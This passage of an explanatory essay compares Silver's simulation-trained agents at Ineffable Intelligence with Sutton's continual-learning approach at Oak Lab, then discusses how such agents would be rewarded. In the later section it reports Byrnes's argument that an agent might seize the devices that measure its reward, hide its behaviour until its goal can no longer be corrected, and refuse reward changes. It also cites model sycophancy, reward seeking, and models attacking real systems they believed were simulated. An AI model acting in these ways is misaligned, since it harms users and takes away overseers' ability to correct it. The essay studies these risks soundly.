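Silver and his co-author now lead companies with different views on where experience should come from. Silver left Google DeepMind and started Ineffable Intelligence in London. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round ever in Europe (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). In June it still had no product (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*).

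Huang and Lin, who write as investors, say in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company will use no pretraining or imitation, and that its agent will learn from the consequences of its actions in "a world built to teach it". NVIDIA, which is developing the computing systems with Ineffable, describes models that learn through simulation and experience. The forecasting company FutureSearch points to job advertisements for a "Simulated Universes" team. It reports that Ineffable considers simulation the fastest and safest route, and hopes that simple goals will lead agents to develop trade, communication and tool use.

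This is close to *Reward Is Enough* put into practice, with a designed environment in place of nature. It also returns to training in simulation, the method whose agents, in the 2025 paper, had failed to transfer to reality. Silver would presumably answer that those simulators were too small and simple. No published result tests this yet. According to FutureSearch, he said in October 2026 that he expected "strong evidence within a year".

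Sutton has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they call synthetic data "a big mistake" because of the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent can hold only a rough approximation of the world, and the right approximation depends on where the agent is and what it is doing, so it has to keep updating what it knows. Training it fully in advance, on any amount of generated data, would prepare it for the simulator's world instead of the one it meets.

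In continual learning, a network that trains on something new often loses older skills, which is called catastrophic forgetting. It can also gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. Sutton and colleagues showed in 2024 that an algorithm called continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a small number of little-used units in the network, can prevent this second loss. Sutton now says the ideas behind it can also cure forgetting, but the 2024 experiments didn't solve that separate problem.

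The robotics results suggest where each approach should work. Swift's simulator was far simpler than the world, but it captured nearly everything that mattered in a race, and 50 seconds of real flight supplied the rest. A simulator for a health assistant would have to model the patient. Silver could still be right if what his agents acquire in simulation is a general skill at learning and reasoning rather than knowledge of particular facts. AlphaZero is not encouraging here, since a network that had mastered chess could not play Go. Sutton's approach avoids the gap between simulation and reality, but it again yields only one result a month.

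### What the agent would be trying to do

Both companies still have to decide what to reward. Silver and Sutton propose a reward that a neural network computes from the agent's interactions with the user and the world. For a user who wants to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and for one who wants to learn Spanish, it might use exam results. User feedback, such as reports of satisfaction, would adjust which signals the network uses and how it weights them. The agent would optimise the measured signals from day to day, while the system as a whole would optimise the user's satisfaction. A small amount of human feedback could therefore guide a large amount of learning.

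Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on agents of this kind, agrees that they could become extremely capable but objects that the proposal doesn't settle their motives. An agent that plans far better than people and maximises a mixture of heart rate, sleep and steps might do best by forcing the user to exercise, or by taking control of the devices that record the numbers. Feedback can change the mixture, but Byrnes expects every mixture of such signals to be dangerous when maximised, so adjusting it wouldn't give the agent a good goal.

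Developers now deal with this by watching for bad behaviour and changing the reward, and Byrnes expects that to keep working for some time. It fails once an agent can foresee the correction, because the agent then has a reason to hide what it is doing until its developers can no longer change its goal. The reward also shapes the agent only through what the agent has already experienced, so the agent's goals may differ from the reward. Byrnes compares this to people who avoid an addictive drug, even though it would be rewarding, because they don't want to become someone who craves it. An agent could refuse a change to its reward in the same way.

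Byrnes adds that language models get much of their considerate behaviour from imitating people. An agent that learns without human data would lack this starting point, so the objection is strongest against Ineffable's plan. He thinks that a suitable reward probably exists, since human drives make some people kind and cooperative, but that nobody knows how to write it.

Silver and Sutton anticipate part of this problem. They take the standard example of a system told to maximise paperclip production, and reply that people could change its reward when they became concerned, long before it used up the Earth's resources. People already adjust the goals they set for one another when they see someone gaming those goals. Silver and Sutton concede that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

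The evidence so far supports a limited version of their answer. Feedback corrects faults that people notice, such as the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update, but users' approval, the signal at the top of Silver and Sutton's design, helped cause that sycophancy. Feedback would also do little against a reward-seeking model, such as the late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested. Neither case involved an agent that learns continually from its own experience, so they can't show how likely Byrnes's worst case is.

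Silver and Sutton also see a safety benefit in slow real-world feedback. An agent that has to wait for the results of a drug trial can't improve faster than the trials finish, which gives people time to respond. Training in simulation removes that limit, but mistakes during training harm nobody, and developers can study the agent before it acts on anything real. They would still have to find out whether it behaves the same way outside the simulation. The 2026 security tests, in which models attacked real systems that they had been told were simulated, show that an agent may not treat the two differently enough.
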